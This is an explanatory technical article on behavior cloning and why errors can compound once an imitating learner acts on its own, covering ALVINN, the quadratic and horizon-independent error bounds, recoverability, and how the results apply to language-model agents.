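# Why cloning selected expert behavior can fail once the learner acts on its own

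## Copying an expert by supervised learning

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by example. A computer records what an expert sees and does while performing the task, and a learner then trains to predict the expert's action in each situation. Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that uses demonstrations instead of a score. Engineers have applied it to cars, robots and computer games, largely because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a formula that grades every possible attempt. AI developers also use it, under the name supervised fine-tuning, to turn language models into agents that operate a web browser or repair software.

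The learner trains on situations that the expert encountered. Once it acts on its own, its actions determine the situations it encounters, and it may do badly in them even if it predicted the expert very well on the recordings. This happens in some cases, but in others plain cloning works about as well as any more elaborate method. We need a few definitions to tell these cases apart.

### A recorded driver

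Suppose a person drives a van along a country road while a camera films the road ahead and a computer logs the steering. The driver is the expert. The state is the information each decision is based on, here the camera image, and the action is the steering direction. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The driver has a policy, even if nobody could write it down. On a straight stretch, it puts nearly all the probability on "straight ahead", and at a fork it may split the probability between left and right. One drive yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The horizon is the number of decisions in the trajectory. At 25 steering decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 15,000.

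When the van drives itself, a log of that drive is on-policy data for the learner, because the learner's own steering led to the states in it. The recording of the human driver is off-policy data, because someone else's actions determined what the camera recorded. These terms describe only where the states come from, not who supplies the right answers. An expert passenger in the self-driving van could note at each moment how they would have steered, which would give an expert's answers on the learner's states. This is the idea behind DAgger, an algorithm that a later section explains. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) treats the source of the states and the source of the training signal as separate choices in any training method, and keeping them separate clears up much of the confusion about imitation.

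### The cloning objective

Take n recorded trajectories of H decisions each, and write s and a for the state and the action at step h of trajectory i. Behavior cloning picks the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i \le n,\; h \le H} \log \pi(a_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h})$$

where Π is the set of policies that the learner can represent, for instance every setting of a neural network's weights. In words: go through the recordings, look up the probability that the learner gave to what the expert really did, take the logarithm, add everything up and make the total as large as possible. A decision to which the learner gave probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the total. One to which it gave 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so confident mistakes cost a great deal.

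Maximizing the sum also selects the policy under which the recorded drives, taken as whole trajectories, would have been most probable. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each next state given the state and action before it. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so the learner can maximize the product without a model of how vans and roads behave. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds its analysis on it.

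All this is ordinary supervised learning. A photo classifier trains on pairs of pictures and labels until it assigns high probability to the right labels. In cloning, the camera image replaces the photograph and the driver's steering replaces the label. The learner needs no reward or simulator, and it doesn't have to drive during training. The method doesn't require a good expert either. Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy, and copying a bad habit improves the objective exactly as much as copying a good one.

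The user of the van cares about how the whole drive goes. In the theory, this is the expected total reward over a trajectory that the learner produces, and the usual measure of success is how far this reward falls short of the expert's. The formula above does not include this shortfall, but the hope is that predicting the expert's actions well will also keep it small.

### The assumption that fails

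In supervised learning, a model that makes few errors on its training examples will, given enough of them, make few errors on new examples from the same distribution. For photographs, it is often reasonable to assume that the distribution stays the same, since calling one picture a cat has no effect on which picture comes next. But when a model drives a car, a turn slightly too far to the left changes the next image it receives, and the one after that.

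Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observed that people usually treat imitation as a standard supervised problem although the learned policy influences its own future inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the mismatch an exact form. Write d with the subscript π for the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the steps of the task, π* for the expert, and ℓ(s, π) for the error that π makes in state s. Cloning minimizes

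$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

whereas the learner's behavior on the road depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

The two expressions differ only in the subscript. The states in the first stay fixed as the learner changes, but in the second, every change to the policy also changes the states on which it is judged. Nobody can calculate those states for a real road, so one has to let the learner drive and observe which states it reaches. In the worst case, the gap in performance between the clone and the expert grows with the square of the horizon. We derive this result in the next section.

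Testing the learner on held-back images from the recording does not expose the problem, because those images come from the same driver. If a learner disagrees with the driver on one held-back image in a thousand, it would disagree about 15 times over 15,000 decisions, provided it kept seeing images like the driver's. Whether it does depends on what happens just after a disagreement, when the van is slightly off its line. The learner may have learned enough from bends and wandering lanes to steer back and correct the error, or it may steer further off, and the test does not measure which it will do.

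### ALVINN, and a driver who was too good

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered this difficulty in the late 1980s while building ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van full of computers.

In the 1988 paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version of the network on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of a human's driving. The program that drew the scenes also supplied the correct steering for each one. The scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training data included views from off the center line. On new drawn scenes, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90 percent of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau also discussed future training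 on a human driver and warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to see how to return to the center after a mistake.

Drawn scenes had their own costs. They took about six hours to generate, a network that had trained on gentle curves got confused by sharp ones, and multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complicated drawing program. So Pomerleau switched to live imitation. As Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes it, a person drives at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network takes in camera images of 30 by 32 pixels and adjusts itself to reproduce the person's steering. (The training target was a smooth hump of activity over 30 output units, centered on the driver's direction, and not the log-probability above. The principle is the same.)

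A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every training image shows the road from there. The network gets no examples of the view from near the edge or of steering back to the middle, although a sloppier driver would have supplied some.

One remedy was to have the driver swerve on purpose so the network could learn to steer back. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), explains why this would be impractical. Someone would have to turn learning off while the van headed for the edge of the road and on again while it returned, or the network would learn to leave the road too. Training would also require many swerves in many settings, and swerving in traffic is dangerous.

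Pomerleau altered the images instead. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, to produce 14 more images in which the van appeared to be off its true position. Pomerleau labeled each new image with the steering that would bring the displaced van to the point the driver had been aiming at, which he assumed was a fixed distance ahead. If the van appeared too far to the right, for example, the label was a turn to the left. A variant in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* also rotated the images by up to six degrees.

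The altered images had to look realistic. Shifting an image uncovers ground that the camera never filmed, and the first method for filling the gap smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear was correlated with the correct steering, so the network learned to rely on it and then drove poorly on real roads, where there was no smear. Filling the gap along the direction of the road cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 units to 2.2. After training on images altered this way, ALVINN drove on dirt roads, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

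Shifting the images worked because geometry determines both what the camera would have seen and how a good driver would have responded. Few other tasks have a simple way to generate the missing examples. In programming, for instance, each example would need the state of a software project after a bad edit and what a skilled programmer would do next, and shifting pixels can't produce either.

### Language models as learners

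The definitions apply to language models in two ways, depending on what counts as one action. Nie counts each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software and count a whole turn as one action. A turn consists of the model's reasoning and its call to a tool, such as a search through the files.

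| | Recorded driver | Language model, by token | Language-model agent, by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Camera image | Prompt and text so far | Task, earlier turns and what the tools returned |
| Action | Direction of steering | Next token | One turn, with its reasoning and tool call |
| Trajectory | One drive | One complete answer | One attempt at the task |
| Horizon | Number of steering decisions | Number of tokens | Number of turns |

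The training objective is the same whether an action is a turn or a token, because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's trajectories maximizes the total log-probability, and Li and colleagues accordingly list it and behavior cloning as one method. The definition of an action does matter for any statement about the horizon, since an attempt with 40 turns of 300 tokens each has 40 decisions if an action is a turn and 12,000 if it is a token.

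The assumption also fails here, where the learner's own words are part of the state. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train small models to operate websites by imitating a stronger one. Because web pages are long, their agent sees only the current page and everything it wrote in earlier steps, including its notes. If it wrongly notes that an order is complete, it will read that note at every later step. Recordings of a capable teacher are unlikely to contain many such notes or show how to handle them.

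### What "selected" can mean

Hardly anyone clones everything an expert ever did. Somebody chooses, and the choice can fall on people, on whole trajectories or on single steps.

Choosing people means deciding whose behavior to record, such as a careful driver's rather than a careless one's, or a senior engineer's rather than a trainee's. When the expert is a model, this means choosing the teacher. The choice determines both the labels and the states, because a different driver would have steered differently and seen different views.

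Researchers select trajectories after recording them. Ishmam and Marino use the simplest kind of success filter, keeping a teacher's attempt only if it reached the goal. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) describes a similar filter for agents that write practice problems, where an attempt is kept only if a checker finds the finished problem consistent and solvable. Other filters also consider the teacher's conduct. In *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), which concerns models that manage their own working memory, the researchers discard attempts that reach the wrong answer, as well as those in which the teacher skipped required reading or was late in clearing out old material. A success filter alone can let through an attempt that contains a serious mistake if the expert corrected it in time.

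Step selection keeps some steps of a trajectory and discards others. It can keep a correction and drop the mistake that made it necessary, which a filter on whole trajectories cannot do. Recording only the return half of a swerve would have been an example. ALVINN's live training selected steps in another way. The program kept a stock of 200 images and, for each new batch, discarded the ten that the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the curves.

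A cloned driver might end up in a field for several reasons. Small errors may have compounded, in which case the question is how fast error grows with the length of the drive. The learner may also have copied the driver's steering without the reason behind it. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because it had learned to steer largely by the ditch. The learner may have lacked information the driver used, such as a remembered warning sign that the camera had not filmed. Or a filter may have removed a recording of the very view the learner needed because it came from a drive that went badly.

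## How small errors compound over a task

Ross and Bagnell showed, in a short proof that assumes very little about the task, that the learner's total error can grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

### The argument in steps

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over H steps. The argument has three premises:

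- On the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with probability ε, averaged over the steps. Write ε_h for the probability at step h, so that the H values add up to Hε.
- No step costs more than 1.
- The learner comes with no guarantee after its first disagreement. It may be in a state that no recording contains, and it may pay the full cost at every step from then on.

Now picture two identical vans, one driven by the expert and one by the learner.

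1. The vans start in the same place, and chance events such as gusts of wind affect both alike for as long as they do the same things. Until the learner first disagrees, both vans are in the same state and have paid the same cost.
2. The first disagreement can fall on step h only if the learner disagrees with the expert in the state that the expert reaches at step h. The probability of this is at most ε_h.
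3. From step h to the end there are H − h + 1 steps, and the learner can lose at most 1 on each.
4. Multiplying the probability by the loss and adding up over all steps gives

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

The second inequality is loose because it counts every mistake as if it happened at the first step. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is εH(H+1)/2, about half the final bound. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) reaches the same bound more directly. Along the expert's path, the learner disagrees with the expert Hε times on average, and each disagreement can widen the performance gap by at most H.

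The extra cost also can't exceed H, since there are only H steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, therefore write the bound as the smaller of H and εH², up to a constant. So the quadratic bound is informative only if ε is below 1/H, or less than one expected disagreement in the whole task. For the earlier ten-minute drive, with one disagreement in a thousand decisions, εH² is 225,000. This is 15 times the number of decisions, so the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire drive.

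### A slip that is never repaired

Suppose a learner imitates a bookkeeper and gets 1% of its additions wrong. If it is adding up separate receipts, each slip spoils one total and the next receipt starts afresh. If it is keeping a running balance and never checks back, every balance after the first slip is wrong as well. The balance at step h is right only if all h additions so far were right, which has probability 0.99^h. The expected number of wrong balances is then

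$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-0.99^{h}\right)$$

There are also cases in between. One that Ross and colleagues cite, and that Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, works out in full, concerns a learner that labels a sequence of items which all have the same label. It repeats its previous label each time, except for a small chance of switching to the other one. A slip then lasts until a second slip happens to undo it. With a 1% slip rate, the expected number of bad steps in the three cases is:

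| Steps in the task | Slip repaired at once | Slip undone only by another slip | Slip never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 901 |

Without repair, the expected number of bad steps is about seventy times as high in the 100-step task as in the 10-step task, compared with ten times as high with immediate repair. The quadratic growth slows in longer tasks. From 100 steps to 1,000, the expected number of bad steps without repair rises only about 24-fold, because by then most steps are already bad.

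### Three states that reach the bound

In the running balance, a slip carries forward whatever the learner does next. A clone can also prolong a mistake through its own choices, even when recovering would be easy. The standard example, which both Sokolov and Janson use in their lectures, has three states. Here it is as a van with two actions, "turn" and "hold".

The van starts at a gate, where turning leads onto a road and holding leads into a field. After that, holding keeps the van on the road or in the field, wherever it already is, and turning switches it to the other. Each step in the field carries a penalty of 1, and all other steps carry none. The expert turns at the gate and then holds for the rest of the task, incurring no penalty. If the van were ever in the field, the expert would turn.

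Suppose the learner holds at the gate with probability Hε (so ε can be at most 1/H) and always holds on the road and in the field. Its average error on the expert's states is then exactly ε. The gate is one of the H steps, so an error probability of Hε there adds ε to the average. The learner makes no errors on the road. It is always wrong in the field, but the expert never goes there, so those errors don't count toward the average.

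With probability Hε, however, the van enters the field and stays there for the remaining H − 1 steps, so it spends εH(H − 1) steps there on average. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner agrees with 99.9% of the expert's decisions but spends an average of 9.9 steps in the field. If it turned back after one step in the field, the average would be 0.1.

This shows that, if we know only the error rate ε, the bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor, but not that training would produce such a learner. Every recording begins with the expert turning at the gate, so a learner that repeats what it saw would turn there too. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about Ross and Bagnell's example, where they find that cloning performs as well as the expert after one recorded trajectory.

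### Recoverability

The van in the field could have been back on the road one step later. Whether a slip has a remedy is a property of the task and the expert, and researchers measure it by letting the expert take over after one wrong action. Let Q*_h(s, a) be the expected cost from step h to the end if someone takes action a in state s and the expert makes every later decision. The task is μ-recoverable if

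$$Q^*_h(s,a) - Q^*_h(s,\pi^*(s)) \le \mu$$

for every step h, state s and action a. In words, a single wrong action followed by expert driving never costs more than μ extra. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, suggest thinking of this constant as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

A slight drift within a wide lane does almost no harm because the expert corrects it on the next decision, so μ is near zero. For a missed motorway exit, μ is the length of the detour to the next exit, which doesn't grow with the length of the journey. After a car drives off a cliff, no later action helps, so μ is about as large as the number of steps in the task. Swamy and colleagues use a problem of this last kind, which they call CLIFF, alongside the three-state problem, which they call LOOP.

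Ross and colleagues show that a small μ limits the extra cost caused by the learner's errors. They compare letting the learner act for the first h steps before the expert takes over with having the expert take over one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who makes one decision, in a state the learner reached by itself, so the later handover increases the cost by at most μ times the probability that the learner gets that decision wrong. Adding up these increases, from an immediate handover to none at all, gives a total extra cost of at most μHε′, where ε′ is the learner's error rate on its *own* states. With μ fixed, this bound is linear in the horizon H, and DAgger's guarantee depends on it.

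Cloning, though, controls ε, the error on the expert's states, and ε′ can be far larger. In the three-state problem, μ is 1, about as forgiving as a task can be while mistakes still matter, yet the clone's loss still grows with the square of the horizon. The expert knows how to leave the field but never had to, so the recordings don't show how. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues prove that for any learner that has only recordings, there is a task with μ of 1 or more in which the expected loss grows this fast.

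A clone is safer if the expert's recordings include the states it might stray into. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) measures this with a ratio C, where no state is more than C times as common in the learner's driving as in the expert's. Then ε′ is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. If the expert had spent one step in fifty in the field, C would be about 50, and CμHε would be the smaller bound for any task of more than 50 steps. If the expert never enters the field, C is infinite and only the H²ε bound remains. Pomerleau's shifted camera images also gave the clone examples of states it might stray into.

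### What compounding is not

A constant error rate is enough to make AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so this decline, though often cited as evidence of compounding, doesn't establish it. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of completing 200 steps without an error is 0.99^200, or about 13%, for both the separate receipts and the running balance. But the expected number of wrong totals is 2 for the receipts and 114 for the balance, where an error carries into later totals. Detecting compounding therefore requires looking at what happens after a mistake, which a success rate alone doesn't measure.

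Toby Ord of Oxford fitted the constant-rate model to real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from the research organization METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time described the results fairly well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time.

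In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data and found that every model's failure rate falls as the task proceeds. With Hamilton's typical value for the shape of the curve, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate predicts 25%. If mistakes mainly led to more mistakes, we would expect the failure rate to rise. But the falling rate is only weak evidence against compounding, because tasks differ in difficulty. Ord pointed out in 2025 that averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate even if the rate within each task is constant.

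A learner can also fail on new inputs that its own actions did not cause. For example, a van that learned to drive in summer may steer badly in snow. One can distinguish this from compounding error by letting the expert drive while the learner only predicts the expert's actions. If the learner predicts badly on the expert's snowy drive, it has failed to generalize. If it predicts well there but badly on its own drive along the same road, its own actions have led it into situations it handles poorly.

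*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steered a car in a racing game and left the track three or four times per lap. More recordings of the expert didn't fix the problem. The learner's errors on held-out images were close to its errors on the training images, which rules out overfitting. The model wasn't too weak either, because a simple linear predictor was adequate for the task.

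A third possibility with language models is that performance declines simply because the context has grown long. Suppose an agent repairing software makes worse decisions at turn 40 than at turn 5. It may be reacting to its earlier mistakes, or it may be losing track of relevant details. To separate the two, one can replace its history with an expert's history of the same length that contains no mistakes and reaches a comparable point in the repair. If the agent still does badly, it has a problem with length. If it does well, the content of its own history is the more likely cause. If both problems are present, the expert's history would remove only part of the decline.

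### How far the argument reaches

The quadratic bound is an upper limit for the worst task and the worst behavior after a first mistake. In many tasks, mistakes do less damage. Bagnell recommends treating the horizon as the time over which one mistake can have an effect, which may be much shorter than the task. If the van always recovers within 50 decisions, 15 disagreements in a ten-minute drive cause at most about 750 bad steps out of 15,000.

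The bound also takes ε as given and does not address how small training can make it. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this question for tasks with a finite set of states S, where knowing the right action in one state does not help the learner choose in any other. With N recorded trajectories from a deterministic expert, cloning has an expected loss of at most about |S|H²/N. They also proved that in the worst case no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can ask the expert questions while it practices, because some states never come up during training and the learner can only guess in them. This theorem is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's, which covers only what follows from a given error rate.

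The theorem depends on the states having nothing in common. A real driver handles a bend in the ninth minute much the same way as in the first, and a learner can use that similarity. In their later paper, Rajaraman and colleagues study an expert who scores each action by a weighted sum of d known features, with the same weights at every step. Their learner works from recordings alone, and its loss grows as dH/N, apart from logarithmic factors, so it is linear in the horizon. Applying the Ross and Bagnell argument step by step to the same kind of expert would still give a quadratic bound. The quadratic growth therefore comes partly from the method of analysis. By measuring error over whole trajectories, Foster and colleagues removed it from the bound for cloning itself, under suitable conditions.

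The horizon also seems to matter more in some settings than in others. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained learners to control simulated bodies and divided their losses by both the horizon and the prediction error, so that any remaining growth would indicate compounding. The growth was strong for cloning and weaker for DAgger. Cloning was competitive on easier bodies such as a walker but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little dependence on the horizon when the learner could represent the expert's policy. The paper therefore suggests that errors compound mainly because the learner can't represent that policy, rather than because it has too few recordings.

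## When cloning does not compound, and when it compounds faster

When a learner uses the same network at every step, the quadratic bound combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. In the first, a mistake does the most damage because it comes alone and ruins every step after it. In the second, the error rate per step after training is highest because the learner is wrong throughout the few trajectories it gets wrong, so a single mistake can do little further damage. Foster and colleagues avoid this double counting by measuring error over whole trajectories. Under the conditions listed below, their bound for plain cloning does not grow with the horizon.

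### Counting mistakes by the trajectory

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let ρ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a trajectory, and let the total reward for a trajectory lie between 0 and R. If the learner never disagrees, it earns what the expert would have earned; otherwise it earns at most R less. The learner's expected reward is therefore at most Rρ below the expert's.

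Unlike the error rate per step, ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner drives. The two identical vans pass through the same states until the drivers first disagree, so a disagreement somewhere along the route is exactly as likely on the expert's drives as on the learner's. A low ρ measured on the expert's drives therefore stays low when the learner drives, and the change of states adds no further error.

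If every candidate policy is also deterministic, a short calculation bounds ρ after training. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ρ of trajectories matches all n recordings with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). With |Π| candidate policies, the probability that any policy with at least this much disagreement matches every recording is at most |Π|e^(−ρn), which equals a small number δ when ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n. The horizon does not appear in the bound because one mistake anywhere in a recording rules a policy out.

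Neural networks output probabilities and rarely match every recorded action, so this argument has to allow for some error. If the objective counts wrong actions, one wrong turn in a drive of 15,000 decisions adds only 1/15,000 to the average error, and the factor of H can return if training leaves such errors behind. With the logarithmic objective, the length of the drive does not dilute the mistake, because the whole drive becomes improbable if the network gives even one recorded decision a probability near zero.

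Maximizing this objective brings the learner's distribution over whole trajectories close to the expert's. Foster and colleagues measure the closeness of two distributions P and Q by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. They prove that the loss is at most 4R times this distance, and that with probability at least 1 − δ, training brings the distance down to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n or less. Together these give

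$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded trajectories and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. A trillion candidates would raise this bound only to 2.5%. A real network has infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of its complexity replaces log |Π|.

The bound has these conditions:

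- Π contains the expert's policy (realizability).
- The expert is deterministic.
- The range R does not grow with the horizon. A task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure has R = 1 at any length. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound is linear in the horizon, as it would be for mistakes that have no effect on each other.
- The complexity log |Π| does not grow with the horizon either. This is plausible if the same parameters serve every step, as in a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| is proportional to H, and if every step also carries a reward, the growth is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved the quadratic rate for tasks of that kind, so the two results agree.
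- Training comes close to the best possible value of the logarithmic objective.

### A walker, a video game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on tasks of adjustable length. They gave each learner the same architecture as its expert but fresh random weights, so the learner could represent the expert. They also rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total reward the same at every length.

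In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right. With a fixed number of recordings, the learner's loss was about the same for tasks of 50 steps as for tasks of 500. In the Atari game Beamrider, the loss fell slightly as the task got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer recordings contain more examples. Because of the rescaling, a flat curve means that the loss in the original points grows linearly with task length, as the theory predicts.

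The result was different in the text experiment, where a small transformer learned to complete strings of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, and its loss rose clearly as the number of symbols to add went from 10 to 40. Foster and colleagues explain this by the fourth condition, since longer strings require a more complicated expert. In support, they report that a rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with length. In a simple driving game, both the measure and the loss rose only a little. The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the bound can guarantee for language tasks. A long software repair probably also takes more skill per decision than a short one, so a learner may do worse on it even if its errors never compound.

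Held-out recordings were also more informative here than they were for the recorded driver. Over one training run on Walker2d, the logarithmic loss on held-out recordings tracked the reward the learner earned when acting on its own. The link was weaker when the learner was trained with squared error, and some versions of the learner with almost the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

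### What questions to the expert can add

Foster and colleagues prove that no method, even one that lets the learner question the expert during practice, improves on cloning's rate for every set of policies. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate experts in which every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times H/n. A single wrong action in this task adds at most 1 to the loss, as in the three-state problem.

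For example, suppose one drive in a thousand takes place on snow from start to finish, and the two candidate experts differ only in how they steer on snow. After 1,000 practice drives, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never driven on snow. In that case, having an expert available to answer questions during practice doesn't help, because the learner never reaches a situation where the two experts differ. It then has to guess how to steer on snow, and if it guesses wrong, it is wrong at every step of every snowy drive.

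Asking the expert questions can still help in particular tasks, and the same paper gives examples. If each step has its own policy, DAgger's bound replaces R with the recoverability constant μ, which may be far smaller. In another example, the expert's first move is random in a very complicated way, but a simple second move makes up for any first move. A cloning method needs a huge number of recordings to imitate the first move. A learner that can ask questions doesn't need to imitate it and can learn the second move from a few attempts. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, and they expect interaction to help in practice for reasons that the theory does not yet describe.

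### An expert who varies

Human drivers don't always do the same thing in the same place, and when an expert's choices are partly random, a single recording is no longer enough to rule out a policy. One right turn at a fork is enough to reject "always turn left", but it takes thousands of drives to distinguish a driver who turns left half the time from one who turns left 52% of the time.

The loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes about four times as many. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

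$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}}+\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the final reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert, and the earlier bound returns. It is never more than R², so with a fixed reward range the horizon still does not matter. If every step can earn up to 1, σ² can be as large as H², and the learner may need a number of recordings that grows with the square of the horizon. Questions do not remove this requirement, because the matching lower bound also covers learners that ask them. The requirement becomes linear if no single action, good or bad, changes the expert's expected total by more than a constant.

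### A learner that cannot represent the expert

Realizability is the condition most likely to fail when the learner is smaller than the expert or sees less. Suppose that even the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert on a share ε₀ of the expert's steps. For cloning that minimizes the number of wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; RH\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon_0\right)$$

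where the sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor. More recordings shrink the first term, but RHε₀ remains, and in the worst case the loss really is this large. If the best policy is instead close to the expert over whole trajectories, in a strict sense, the factor of H disappears. But a small mismatch per step can be a large one per trajectory. If a camera misleads the learner in one frame out of a thousand, nearly every drive of 15,000 decisions contains a misleading frame.

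The simulated bodies in *To Distill or Decide?* are one such case, and the loss from cloning grew strongly with the horizon. The experts had the exact state of the body, including its velocity, while the learners had only the three most recent images. The tasks lasted from 50 to 450 steps.

These experiments differ from the Walker2d tests in more than realizability. The later learners worked from images, two of the three bodies were harder to control, and training used squared error instead of the logarithmic objective. The objective is unlikely to explain the difference in results by itself, because Foster and colleagues got similar results with squared error on Walker2d. The comparison supports the paper's explanation that the mismatch between learner and expert is the main cause, but an experiment that changed only what the learner can represent would be stronger evidence.

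The paper's theory suggests that whether a mismatch accumulates depends on how the hidden state changes. In its model, each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. If the hidden state changes at random at every step, old observations carry no information about the current state, and the probability that the learner departs from the expert at some step grows in proportion to δH, up to a constant, where H is the horizon. If the hidden state changes predictably, the learner can use earlier observations to help infer the current state, and an ideal learner's total loss stays near δ at any horizon.

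### Actions that are never exactly right

A steering angle is continuous, so if the expert steers at 3.000 degrees and the learner at 3.001, they disagree. This makes ρ equal to 1 from the first moment and the bound Rρ useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this precise in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner can closely approximate a smooth function from enough of its values and still have zero probability of matching a new value exactly. One has to measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's instead, and the damage then depends on how the system responds to small deviations.

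One might expect no trouble if the system itself damps them. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effect of any nudge shrinks exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. They prove that error can grow exponentially even there. In their worst case, a learner can get its average error on the expert's data down to some small εₙ with n recordings, but its error when it acts is at least a constant times

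$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \text{a cap}\right\}$$

where the cap depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. It doubles every 14 steps or so, and the learner has to halve εₙ each time to keep up.

A learner's own steering can cause this growth. Suppose a road slopes up at both edges, so that a van left alone drifts toward the middle and halves its offset at every step. The expert speeds this up by also steering toward the middle by 0.6 of the offset at the start of each step, which leaves the van just past the center line. A learner that steers by the same amount in the wrong direction multiplies the offset by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at every step. After 50 steps, an offset of one millimeter has grown to about 12 centimeters, whereas with no steering it would have shrunk to almost nothing.

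A learner needs good recordings to identify the right direction, and the proof assumes there are too few. It uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose corrections are right for that system but destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing is safe in both systems but doesn't imitate the expert, while a smooth policy that does imitate the expert destabilizes one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and steering at random both produced larger errors than cloning at first, but ended up better than every learned policy.

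The theorem covers any method that learns only from recordings, including methods that also use information about rewards. But it applies only to learners that don't know how the system responds to actions and whose policy is simple, meaning that the policy depends smoothly on the current state alone and any randomness is the same in every state. More complicated policies can avoid compounding errors in this construction. If the system may be unstable without an expert in control, there are tasks in which no policy learned from recordings can avoid them.

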